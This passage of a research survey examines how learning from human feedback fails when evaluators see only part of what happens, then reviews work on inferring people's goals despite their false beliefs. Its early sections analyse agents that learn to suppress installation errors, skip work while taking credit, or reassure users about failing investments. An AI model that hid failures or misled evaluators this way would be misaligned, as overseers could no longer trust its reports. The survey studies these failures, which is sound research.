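| Install and suppress errors | 3 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

Installing normally is the best policy, but at 10% or 50% suspicion the agent learns to suppress errors instead. At 50%, a hidden failure appears to be worth −2 but is actually worth −5, so its value is overestimated by 3. Hidden failures happen half of the time, so the average overestimate, E⁺, is 1.5, compared with 0 for normal installation. This is why suppressing errors appears to be worth 1 more than installing normally when it is actually worth 0.5 less.

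Suppressing errors matters only when the installation fails. It then replaces an error message worth −4 with an ambiguous log worth 1 − 6h, which raises the agent's reward as long as the evaluator's suspicion, h, is below 5/6, or about 83%. An evaluator who thinks a hidden failure is four times as likely as a skipped installation (h = 0.8) still rewards the agent for hiding errors.

For any penalty r, the threshold is 5 / (5 + r), whatever the chance of success. If the evaluator dislikes hidden errors enough to set r at 5, the threshold falls to 50%. A stronger dislike helps because it lowers the evaluator's estimate of every log that might conceal a failure. If r is 0, the learner benefits from hiding errors at any level of suspicion below certainty, but hiding them does the evaluator no harm by their own goals.

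Lang and colleagues checked these calculations in a simulation. They gave a learner a synthetic evaluator's exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of distinct trajectories, fitted rewards to those probabilities and computed the best policy. With the chance of success and the suspicion both set to 50%, the agent suppressed errors in all ten training runs. When they varied the penalty and the suspicion, the agent's behaviour changed exactly where the formula predicted. The simulation confirms the mathematics for a tiny environment, but it had no human participants, so it can't show how suspicious real evaluators are.

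The derivation of the observation return assumes that the learner can assign any value to a whole trajectory, but many learners add up rewards for individual states. Emmons suggested to Filan that such a learner might work out which states people liked and reach them without the display that people disliked. The simulated learner, however, used rewards for individual states and still learned to hide errors.

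### When more suspicion does not help

Making evaluators more suspicious, as the table may suggest, works when installing CUDA is worthwhile but not when it isn't. If the chance of success is only 10%, the true average return is 1 for skipping CUDA, −2.5 for installing it normally and −3.4 for suppressing errors, so the agent should skip it.

At a suspicion of 90%, skipping the installation looks worth −4.4 to the evaluator, who thinks that the agent probably tried, failed and hid the error. A normal installation looks worth −2.5, so the agent attempts it to show that it is not hiding an error. This behaviour, called overjustification, reduces the underestimation error from 5.4 to 0 but lowers the true return by 3.5. At a suspicion of 50%, the agent suppresses errors instead.

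However suspicious the evaluator is, skipping never looks best. An attempt with suppressed errors either fails and produces the same log as skipping, or succeeds visibly and looks much better. So as long as success is possible, the attempt looks better on average than skipping.

Lang and colleagues' second example has the same problem even when an installation is worth attempting. An agent has installed the programming language Python and may add NumPy, a package for numerical work. A normal installation prints nothing if it succeeds, so success looks the same as skipping NumPy. The agent can also request a verbose log, which proves success but is tedious to read. Installing NumPy adds 5 to the return and a failure subtracts 1. If the verbose log also subtracts 1 and the installation works half of the time, the normal installation adds 2 to the average return, the verbose one adds 1.5 and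 skipping adds nothing.

If an evaluator who sees no message thinks there is more than a 30% chance that NumPy installed quietly, skipping the installation looks best. Below 30%, the verbose installation looks best. The normal installation never looks best, because skipping produces the same log without the risk of a visible error. If the evaluator puts the chance at 90%, the agent skips NumPy and gets 4.5 points of credit for work it never did. This counts as both failures, because it also removes an underestimate of 0.25 that the normal installation would have caused. In simulations, the agent's choices matched the formula except in four cases, where it used the verbose installation instead of skipping.

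Changing how the evaluator turns beliefs into choices does not always help either. Another of the paper's examples can be pictured as a robot that can leave a table dirty, wipe it or disinfect it. Disinfecting is best, but occasionally the bottle is empty and the table stays dirty. A wiped table looks the same as a disinfected one, so the evaluator must rate them equally. If they favour clean-looking tables, wiping looks best because it always produces one, and if they favour dirty-looking tables, leaving the table alone does. So disinfecting never comes out ahead, whatever rule the evaluator uses to choose.

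These results concern a learner that treats the evaluator as having seen everything. A learner that has an accurate model of the evaluator's beliefs can avoid some of the failures, but not all.

### An evaluator who knows the policy

Lang and colleagues prove that if an evaluator knows exactly which policy is acting, understands the environment and reasons perfectly about the evidence, their judgements will be right on average, meaning that J_obs equals J for every policy.

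In the CUDA example, such an evaluator would know when an agent always suppresses errors. They would then infer that a log showing only the drivers means a failure, and value it at −5. If success and failure are equally likely, they would estimate the policy's value at 3, which is its true return. They could even give correct feedback on average without seeing any logs, by calculating the policy's expected return.

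Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic because the evaluator would have to interpret the same log differently each time the policy changed. Having accurate beliefs when giving the feedback is not enough. Suppose the evaluator judges a mixture of agents, and half of the logs that show only the drivers conceal a failure. The evaluator is then right to assign such a log a 50% chance of concealing one. But a learner trained on those judgements will suppress every error, so the correct probability for the resulting agent is 100%.

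In another of the paper's examples, the evaluator reasons perfectly about the environment but does not know which policy is acting. Some episodes start in a bad state that looks the same as a good one, and the agent has no control over where it starts. From the bad state, the agent can collect a reward on the way to its destination, but the detour reveals where it started. If the start is bad enough, the agent learns to hide it by giving up the reward and going straight to the destination, because the evaluator then thinks the episode might have started well.

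Evaluators could revise their beliefs as training continues. If they become more suspicious after noticing that agents hide errors, agents will stop hiding them, and the evaluators may then relax again. Filan raised the difficulty of finding beliefs that lead to an agent whose behaviour matches them. Emmons replied that the paper describes the policy that looks best to an evaluator with a given set of beliefs and does not analyse how training might reach a stable result. An evaluator might also choose to be more or less suspicious than the evidence warrants to get a better agent, but the CUDA example with a low chance of success shows that this can't always work.

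### Beyond ordinary RLHF

Developers can also train a language model by direct preference optimisation, which fits the model to people's comparisons without a separate reward model. Lang and colleagues argue that this method has the same problem because it implicitly maximises whatever return function best explains the comparisons. If the comparisons are based on partial observations, that function is the observation return. They base this argument on a theorem by Hejna and Sadigh about a broader class of methods.

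The central step in the proof of Theorem 4.5 requires only a policy that looks better than the best policy but is actually worse, so it applies regardless of the training algorithm. Emmons told Filan that he expects the same trade-off in any process that maximises how good people believe the world to be. It would also arise if a person tried several systems and kept the one whose results looked best.

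The theorem is relevant to current systems because, as Li and colleagues observe, people still evaluate language model agents mainly on final outcomes, without checking the actions and side effects that produced them. Researchers have also found language models misleading human evaluators in experiments, but we can't tell from the theorem alone how common this is. It describes policies that are optimal after unlimited feedback, while real training uses limited data and may stop well short of the optimum.

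### What the model leaves out

The model also simplifies evaluators' thinking by giving them a probability for every possible sequence of states, which nobody could work out for a complex environment. In their later paper, Lang and Forré assume instead that people judge features of a trajectory, such as whether a proof is correct. The evaluator's estimate is then the sum of the features' values, each weighted by how strongly the evaluator believes the feature is present. This version also covers evaluators who see everything but cannot judge it, because the features they believe are present can still differ from the real ones.

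Another limit is that the 2024 model counts only what happens during the interaction, as *RLHS* (2025) notes in its study of people who mispredict how an AI system's advice will affect them. If a user acts on a misleading answer a week later, the model does not count the harm.

Lang and colleagues assume that observations depend only on the state of the environment, so the system in training cannot talk to the evaluator. They give the example of an AI system that manages someone's assets and assures them that the investments are growing when they are not. Such a system would be writing part of the evidence by which the evaluator judges it. The model does not cover this case, which may be its most important omission for language models.

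*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) studies systems that report on the world, using the example of an agent that must say whether code is correct. It proves that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training in a pattern the agent can learn, every robustly capable agent becomes an "evaluation simulator", which gives the answers the evaluator would mark as correct, even when they are false. It also proves that training may still produce a simulator if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, because an honest agent and a simulator give the same answers until the evaluator makes a mistake.

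## Can goals and false beliefs both be inferred from what people do?

A learner could try to infer what people believe as well as what they want, rather than taking their judgements at face value. Most research on this problem uses people's actions rather than their ratings or comparisons, so it belongs to inverse reinforcement learning. The same reasoning applies to feedback, because giving feedback is also an action.

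Suppose someone walks to shop A, which is closed. The learner starts with equal probabilities that they wanted shop A or shop B, and a 70% probability that they thought A was open. Someone who wants A and thinks it is open has a 90% chance of walking there. Someone with any other combination of goal and belief has a 10% chance of walking there, perhaps by mistake. Bayes' rule then gives a new probability for each combination.

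| Wants | Thinks A is | Starting probability | Chance of walking to A | Probability after the walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | open | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| A | closed | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| B | open | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| B | closed | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

The probability that the person wanted A is now 0.87, and the probability that they thought it was open is 0.92. A learner that assumes people's beliefs are true can use only the rows in which the person thinks A is closed. The walk then has a probability of 0.1 under either goal, so the two goals remain equally likely.

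The answer depends on the learner's assumption that there was a 70% chance the person thought A was open. If the learner had assumed 10%, the probability of goal A would have risen only to 0.64. Watching for longer does not always help. A person who walks to A on one day in ten may want B, or may want A and know that it has closed down, and both explanations predict the same walks, however long the learner watches. To tell them apart, the learner has to see what this person does when they think A is open.

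For a longer series of actions, the learner also has to track how the person's beliefs change. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a general formula that weighs every combination of a goal and a history of beliefs. The number of combinations grows quickly, and the paper then assumes that the person knows the true state of the world, which leaves only goals and starting states to infer.

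### False beliefs, temptation and poor planning

A false belief is only one possible reason for a mistake. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a program that also accounts for random error and weakness of will. The program takes as input a simulated person's path around a small map with two doughnut shops, a vegetarian café and a noodle shop. It infers how much the person likes each place, which places they think are open, how random their choices are and how heavily they discount the future.

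The program models weakness of will as hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd. If k is 1, $100 today is worth more than $110 tomorrow, because the $110 counts as only $55. But $110 in 31 days counts as $3.44 and $100 in 30 days as $3.23, so the same person would rather wait the extra day when both payments are far off. Someone who doesn't foresee this reversal may set out for the café, pass a doughnut shop on the way and go in, while someone who foresees it may take a longer route to avoid the shop.

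Suppose the person takes the longer route, past a closed noodle shop, and ends up at the café. They may have been avoiding temptation, or they may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. Evans and colleagues found that if the person firmly believes the noodle shop is open, the route is most plausible when they like noodles a lot. If they don't believe it is open, the route is equally plausible however much they like noodles. The program therefore outputs a range of explanations, each pairing a belief with its own set of preferences.

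Evans and colleagues checked whether these inferences were sensible by asking people to explain the same walks. In one experiment, 31 people wrote explanations for the detour into the doughnut shop and 40 for the longer route. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the program's three highest-scoring explanations for each walk matched theirs. In another experiment, 50 people saw someone choose doughnuts on two trips and the café on one. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that this person really preferred the café, and 54% of the participants thought so. A program that didn't model temptation inferred that the person preferred doughnuts and treated the café trip as random.

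The match between 0.59 and 54% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first is a degree of belief and the second is a share of people. Evans and colleagues also report an interval of 47% to 61% for the 54%, which includes an even split. As in the food-truck study, the comparison measures only agreement with human observers. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority for later work.

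People can also fail because they did not think far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a puzzle in which a player wants a blue gem behind locked doors. The player uses a key to get closer to the gem, without realising that they also need two others, and gets stuck. The paper's program assumes that players do only a limited amount of searching for a plan, carry out the part they have found and then plan again. It infers that the player wanted the blue gem even though they never reached it.

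A learner that allowed only for false beliefs might recover the same goal but conclude that the player had misunderstood the doors. The two explanations call for different help, because telling a player the rules is more useful if they have them wrong than if they know them but planned badly.

### Mistaken ideas about dynamics

Whether a shop is open is a single fact. A mistake about the dynamics affects everything a person does, which gives a learner more evidence of it. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, use that evidence to estimate how a person thinks a system works. They assume that people choose noisily rationally by their own understanding of the dynamics, T:

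Q(s, a) = average over s′ from T of [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

P(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) is how good action a looks to the person in state s. It adds the reward R of the next step to the value V, discounted by a factor γ, of the state s′ that the person expects to reach. That expectation depends on T, the person's beliefs about how actions change the state. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes T matches the true dynamics and solves for R. Reddy and colleagues first watch people perform tasks with a known R and solve for T. They then keep this T fixed and use it to infer what the person wants in new tasks.

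Observing a single task is not enough to infer someone's beliefs, even when their goal is known. If they are trying to reach a target, the program can explain any action by assuming they expected it to take them straight there. A second task with a different target rules this out, because the same action can't lead straight to both. As a further safeguard, the program can assume that whatever the person expected from one button is something that another button really does.

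In a simulation, Reddy and colleagues scrambled the controls of a user on a 7-by-7 grid, so that pressing "left" might move the user down. A learner that assumed the user understood the controls could not recover the user's goals, but a learner that first estimated the misunderstanding from tasks with known goals could. Estimating the goals and the misunderstanding together, without such tasks, worked better than guessing but much worse than estimating the misunderstanding first.

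Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires engines to land a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The program searched for a version of the game's physics in which their play would have made more sense, and found one that ran more slowly. An assistant used this estimate to work out where each button press was meant to take the craft, and chose the action that would take it there in the real game. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

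Reddy and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that they had estimated the players' beliefs correctly, since nobody can observe those beliefs directly. But the assistant also slowed the craft by 30% on average, and a slower craft may be easier to land whatever the player believes. The players' goal was also known throughout, so the human study tested only assistance, while the simulation tested the inference of unknown goals.

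In *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, Gong and Zhang (2020) study a problem closer to RLHF, in which people rate a robot's behaviour while holding mistaken beliefs about the robot. For example, someone who thinks a bulky robot is clumsy might give a low rating to a safe route past a vase. Their method infers the reward and the beliefs together. Exact Bayesian inference is too complex, so they approximate it with simpler probability distributions. They tested the method in a simulation and in a user study in which the robot's appearance biased the participants. They report that it recovered people's true preferences in cases where earlier methods could have got them completely wrong.

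This seems to conflict with the poor results that Reddy and colleagues got from estimating beliefs and rewards together. How well joint estimation works probably depends on how wide a range of beliefs and rewards the designers let the program consider. A narrow range makes the problem easier, but the program can't infer a person's real belief if the range leaves it out.

### People who are still learning

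All of these methods assume that a person's misunderstanding stays the same while the observer watches. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study people who find out what they like as they go, such as a user who tries several genres of film before settling on thrillers. The observer sees the choices but not how much the person enjoyed them.

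What an observer can learn depends on how the person learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues first assume only that the person has no regret in the long run, meaning the average reward they lose by not always choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. An observer can then find the person's favourite by predicting that they will repeat their last choice. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer loses at most 1 more in total than the person does.

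The rest of the person's preferences may stay hidden. Someone who orders the same dish every day has no regret whether the other dishes are worthless or just as good. No observer can tell these cases apart, however long they watch, so any estimate will be badly wrong in at least one of them. A system that has learned only the person's favourite dish has no basis for choosing another when that dish runs out.

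Inference is easier if people make noisily rational choices based on their current estimates, and those estimates approach the truth. The observer can then work out the differences in value from how often the person picks each option, as a learner can with unlimited comparisons. Early choices distort the counts, but their share shrinks as the person makes more choices. For a person who learns at a typical rate, the observer's average error falls roughly with the square root of the number of choices, so halving the error takes about four times as many choices. The guarantee is weakest for options that the person rarely picks.

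This result suggests that a learner can ignore some false beliefs, as long as people discover their mistakes while it is watching. The result does not cover beliefs that can keep people from discovering their mistakes, such as a false belief that a cliff edge is slippery, because the learner then has no accurate choices to count.

### The same behaviour fits opposite goals

In all this work, the researchers assume how a person's wants and beliefs combine to produce actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that without such an assumption, a learner could infer nothing about what the person wants.

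One way to model a person is with a reward function R, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes everything that affects how the person pursues their goals, such as false beliefs, biases and limited foresight. A planner and reward function together explain the person's behaviour π if p(R) = π. The learner sees only π and has to work out both p and R.

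For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects them. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. The person who walked to the closed shop could therefore have any of these combinations, among many others:

| Person | How they choose | What they value | What a helper would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever they in fact do, 0 for anything else | Help them reach closed shops |
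| Anti-rational | Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever they in fact do, 0 for anything else | Keep them from doing what they do |
| Indifferent | Acts the same way whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything |
| Mistaken | Goes where they think they can get what they want | Goods from shop A | Tell them that A is closed |

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner knows what the person would do in every possible situation, and all four explanations still fit, so more observation cannot show which is right. This makes the problem worse than the familiar ambiguities of inverse reinforcement learning. Some of those are harmless, such as whether a constant has been added to every reward, and watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments removes others. With this one, whatever the system does, some reward function that fits the person's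 behaviour would make its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists face a similar problem when many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simplicity favours the rational, anti-rational and indifferent explanations, although they look contrived.

They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program for a planner and a reward becomes a program for the behaviour with one short added instruction that applies the planner to the reward, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour. A few added lines also turn a program for the behaviour into a program for any of the three contrived explanations. The indifferent one, for example, needs only the behaviour and a reward of zero. All three are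 therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.

A sensible explanation also has an opposite that is about equally simple. If a planner p and a reward R explain a person's behaviour, so does the assumption that the person wants −R and does the reverse of what p would recommend for getting it. The two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of the program, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

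Armstrong and Mindermann prove these steps, assuming a programming language that can express such operations briefly. They also claim that the sensible explanation is more complex than the contrived ones, but they offer this as a conjecture, with informal arguments. A sensible explanation has to specify how strong each of a person's biases is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. We cannot tell from the behaviour alone how much of each price was bias. People's judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures and individuals, and even within the same person over time.

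The objection does not depend on this conjecture, because a learner that cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite is already useless. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not help either, because the contrived explanations run about as fast as the behaviour they copy.

An appendix to the paper gives an example of an action with two explanations, both of which treat the person as perfectly sensible. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that only one unlikely hand can beat. Bob is betting very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want to win money and believe from the cards that she is ahead, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe from his confidence that he is ahead. The two goals are exact opposites, but each would lead her to call, given the belief that goes with it.

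As this example shows, the objection matters particularly for belief modelling. If a learner allows a person to believe anything, it can attribute almost any goal to them without assuming that they are irrational.

### Assumptions that can settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgements often agree, so people must share assumptions that did not come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions because they concern what counts as a reasonable goal or a reasonable way to pursue one.

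In the shop example, the learner assumed that someone who wants A and thinks it is open walks there 90% of the time, and that anybody else does so 10% of the time. If we swap the two numbers, the same walk lowers the probability of goal A from 0.5 to 0.27. The learner cannot tell from the walk which numbers are right. The original numbers come from the ordinary assumption that people tend to go towards what they want.

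A designer could look for such assumptions in shared human psychology, as Evans and colleagues did with false beliefs and temptation. One advantage is that psychologists have studied many of the relevant biases. But Armstrong and Mindermann's evidence about cultural differences suggests that human judges agree only partly, and the assumptions will leave out any bias that nobody has identified.

Tasks with known goals, like those Reddy and colleagues used, offer another way to separate false beliefs from goals. If we know a player is trying to land between the flags, we can infer that a crash was a mistake. This requires knowing the goal, which is easy in a game and harder for the open-ended requests people make of a language model. The person must also make the same kind of mistake in the new tasks as in the known ones.

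In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn people's biases from data, given a little help of this sort. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator walking around 14-by-14 grids. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to temptation, and some were overconfident or underconfident about where their steps would take them. Half also chose their moves with some randomness. One version of the network was first trained on 7,000 demonstrations with known goals. Another was given no goals but started as a copy of a rational planner, on the assumption that people are nearly rational, and was then adjusted to fit the data.

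Shah and colleagues scored each method by using it to infer a reward function, finding the optimal plan for that function, and measuring what fraction of the maximum true reward the plan achieved.

| What the network started from | Average score across 12 demonstrators |
|---|---|
| A fixed assumption of perfect rationality | 67.0% |
| A fixed assumption of noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Biases learned from tasks with known goals | 89.5% |
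| Biases learned from a rational starting point | 86.4% |
| Biases learned without either kind of help | 2.6% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's objection in practice. The network without help predicted demonstrators' moves in new grids better than the network with a rational starting point. For a perfectly rational demonstrator, it predicted 72.4% of moves correctly, compared with 63.6%, yet it had learned almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted. Developers therefore can't check a belief model just by testing how well it predicts people's behaviour.

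The gains in the other rows come with some loss of accuracy, because a neural network plans only approximately. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planning algorithm, the score for a rational demonstrator rose from about 87% to 98.1%. They concluded that the loss from approximate planning was much larger than the benefit of learning biases. Their full results are more mixed, because the exact algorithm scored only 8.7% for an unbiased but noisy demonstrator and averaged 71.9% across all 12 demonstrators, well below the networks that learned biases.

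The exact algorithm scored 97.5% even for overconfident demonstrators without noise, although it made no allowance for their false beliefs. Shah and colleagues suggest that results of this kind occur because, in their grids, a demonstrator who reaches the best square and stays there reveals where it is, however poor the route. A false belief about dynamics does little harm to the inference when the person still eventually gets what they want, and more when the belief prevents this, as with the closed shop.

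Shah and colleagues simulated the demonstrators, using biases they had written themselves. They also assumed that each demonstrator had the same bias in every task. They call this a strong assumption, since real people may have different habits in different areas of life.

### When the assumed model is wrong

Choosing a specific bias model instead of learning one is also risky, because the chosen model may be wrong. Shah and colleagues give the example of a graduate student who allows two weeks for a paper, works through the nights and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A learner that attributes this behaviour to a weakness for immediate pleasure may infer that the student enjoys writing all night, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy starting again.

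*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared inference that used the correct model of a simulated person's bias with inference that always assumed noisy rationality. Assuming noisy rationality harmed inference far more than the biases themselves did. For example, a short-sighted person goes to a nearby reward because they do not see a larger one further away. A learner that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one. A learner with the correct model can avoid this mistake.

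No model of a real person will be exactly correct, so it matters how much harm a small error does. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging and one encouraging result about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

The discouraging theorem applies when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model, but whose reward the learner estimates with a squared error of more than half the largest possible value. The proof constructs a person who differs from the model only in very narrow ranges around the recorded actions. These differences hardly change the person's overall behaviour, but they affect all of the learner's data. Hong and colleagues consider this person too contrived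 to be likely in practice.

The encouraging theorem rules such people out. It requires the probability of each action to vary smoothly with the reward, in a way that the paper calls strongly log-concave. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. The average squared error of the inferred reward is then at most

(2 / c) × D

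where D measures how far the person's real behaviour is from what the model predicts for someone with their true goals. D is zero if the predictions are perfect. It is an average over the situations the person actually gets into, so errors elsewhere do not count. The number c is larger when behaviour depends more strongly on the reward. Under these conditions, a better model of the person always gives a tighter limit on the error.

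Hong and colleagues show that when a person has false beliefs about dynamics, D is at most 2 × A × R / (1 − γ)² times the size of the mistake, where A is the number of possible actions, R is the largest reward and γ is the discount factor. This limit can be very loose. With four actions, a largest reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the multiplier is 800, so even a mistake of 0.01 allows a D of 8. With a D that high, the model could predict almost nothing about what the person would do.

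The simulations were more reassuring. Hong and colleagues simulated people in three grids where a step went in an unintended direction 30% of the time, and who underestimated this risk. The error in the inferred reward grew more slowly than D. They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander with simulated players who misjudged the engines. They also recorded ten real players, who tended not to allow enough for gravity, and trained a program to imitate them. As they gradually moved the learner's model from a near-perfect player towards this imitation, the inferred goal became more accurate, with no sudden large errors.

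These tests were easier than the general problem. In each case, the learner had to find only a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. The model of the real players was also made more accurate by mixing in more and more of the right answer, whereas a researcher guessing at people's beliefs may make the model less accurate. The theorem assumes that unlimited data from a correctly modelled person would identify the reward, so it does not address the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raise.

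Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they work out exactly how far behaviour can depart from the standard models before a learner draws wrong conclusions about the reward. Some departures are harmless. A learner that assumes noisy rationality takes the most frequent action in each situation to be the best one, so it will identify the best actions as long as people choose them most often, whatever pattern their errors follow. False beliefs can break this condition, because the action a person chooses most often may be one that would be best only if their beliefs were true. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate conclude that even very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

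A drinks machine with two buttons shows how this fits with the encouraging theorem. The left button gives tea 49% of the time and coffee otherwise, and the right button gives tea 51% of the time. A customer who values tea at 100 more than coffee mixes up the buttons, so they think the left one is better by 2. With β at 1, they press it 88% of the time. A learner that assumes the customer knows the machine misjudges their belief about each button by only two percentage points, but it infers the opposite of their real preference, concluding that they value coffee at 100 more than tea.

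The theorem still holds, but its bound is too loose to rule out the learner's error. Given the customer's real taste for tea, the learner's model predicts that they will press the left button 12% of the time, so D is about 1.5, which is not close to zero. Behaviour also depends very weakly on the reward because the buttons are so similar. If the difference in value can lie anywhere between −100 and 100, 2/c is about 48,000 and the theorem allows a squared error of about 72,500, which is more than the actual squared error of 200², or 40,000.

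The same mistake would hardly matter on a machine whose buttons do clearly different things. Suppose the left button gives tea 98% of the time and the right one 2%, but the customer thinks the left always gives tea and the right always gives coffee. If they value tea at 2 more than coffee, they again press left 88% of the time. The learner assumes they know the true percentages, so it divides 2 by 0.96 and estimates the difference at 2.08.

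## How should a comparison be read when the person is wrong about what comes next?

A learner given only a person's actions cannot separate their goals from their false beliefs without further assumptions. Comparisons of clips provide more information, because a clip shows outcomes as well as actions, and the person can see whether the outcomes are what they wanted. But most clips stop before the task is finished, so the person must also guess how each would have continued. The learner then has to estimate how much the person's judgement depends on what the clips show and how much on those guesses.

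### Four rules for scoring a clip

Researchers have proposed several rules for how people make these comparisons. In each, the person scores both clips and makes a noisily rational choice based on the scores. As before, V(s) is the total reward the person expects from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the total they expect if the system first takes action a. The advantage of the action is Q(s, a) − V(s). If the person expects perfect behaviour afterwards, the best action has an advantage of zero and every worse action has a negative advantage.

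| Rule | Score of a clip | What the person judges |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Σ r(s, a) | The rewards inside the clip |
| Cumulative advantage | Σ [Q*(s, a) − V*(s)] | How close each action comes to the best one, assuming perfect behaviour afterwards |
| Bootstrapped return | Σ r(s, a) + V(last state) | The rewards inside the clip plus whatever they expect to follow |
| Belief-based rule | Σ [Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s)] | How good each action is for a system that will go on to follow policy π |

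Standard RLHF uses the partial return. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed regret, the negative of the cumulative advantage. Their example is two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, it escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet, although most people would presumably prefer the second. Marklund and Van Roy proposed the bootstrapped return. Dandekar and colleagues proposed the belief-based rule, in which π is the policy that the evaluator thinks the trained system will follow.

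When every action has only one possible outcome, the cumulative advantage of a clip is its bootstrapped return (the partial return plus the value of the last state) minus the value of its first state.

### How a false belief becomes a false goal

In the treasure grid, the robot should reach the treasure quickly, and each step gives a reward of −1. Clip A shows one step to the left edge and clip B shows two steps towards the treasure, so the partial returns are −1 for A and −2 for B. If people compare clips by partial return, they should tend to prefer A whatever they believe. But someone who knows that the left edge is a dead end may well prefer B, because it brings the robot closer to the treasure.

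Suppose the robot starts in the second cell of a row of nine, and the treasure, worth 10, is in the eighth. The first cell is seven steps from the treasure, so the value there is 3. Someone who thinks the row wraps around expects the robot to leave the first cell on the left, reappear in the ninth and reach the treasure in two steps, so they put the value at 8.

| | Knows that the row ends: A | B | Thinks that the row wraps: A | B |
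|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Cumulative advantage | −2 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Bootstrapped return | 2 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

The last two rules predict the same choices here, because both clips start in the same cell. With β at 1, someone who knows the layout picks B 88% of the time, and someone who thinks the row wraps picks A 95% of the time.

The two rules lead a learner to different conclusions about the second person. A learner that uses the advantage rule assumes that the person knows the real layout. In that layout, going left can be the best move only if there is a reward on the left, so the learner infers that there is one. Marklund and Van Roy point out that the trained robot would then keep trying to move left from the leftmost cell, where it stays in place.

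A learner that uses the bootstrapped rule can explain the same choices by giving the first cell a high value but no reward. Comparing clips that end in the same cell shows which explanation is right, because the value of the last state cancels out. Someone who likes the left edge for its own sake would prefer a clip in which the robot lingers there, while someone who sees the edge as a shortcut would consider the extra steps a waste. Once the learner has found the reward, it can discard the person's state values and plan with the real layout, which sends the robot to the right.

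### The Alignment Theorem

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works in general under two axioms.

The first axiom requires that some reward function represent the person's preferences between entire futures, which may be uncertain and may never end. The person prefers the future with the higher average reward per step or, if the averages are equal, the one that gets further ahead in total reward.

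The second axiom links these preferences to clips. The person imagines every clip continuing under some policy and dynamics, which may be wrong. They prefer one clip to another exactly when they would prefer the whole imagined future that begins with it. The long-run share of time this future spends in each state must not depend on where the clip ended.

The Alignment Theorem then establishes that some reward function and value function together reproduce all of the person's preferences between clips, and that in any such pair of functions, the reward function ranks entire futures as the person would.

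The proof subtracts from each reward the average reward that the person imagines the system earning in the long run. This average is a single constant because the starting point eventually stops affecting the imagined future, and subtracting a constant from every reward does not change the ranking of endless futures. With the average subtracted, the rewards still to come after a clip add up to a finite number, V, that depends only on the clip's last state.

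People who believe in irreversible events may not meet the condition about the long run. Suppose a working robot earns 1 per step, a broken one earns nothing, and the person thinks that each will stay as it is forever. They prefer any clip that ends with a working robot to any clip that ends with a broken one, however much the broken robot earned before it broke. No finite values can represent this preference for clips of every length, because in a long enough clip a robot could earn more before breaking than the difference in value between a working and a broken robot. If all the clips are short, a large enough difference can represent the preference.

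The axiom can also accommodate even a person who ignores the future. Marklund and Van Roy cover this case by adding a fictitious state with no rewards and supposing that the person imagines every clip continuing there.

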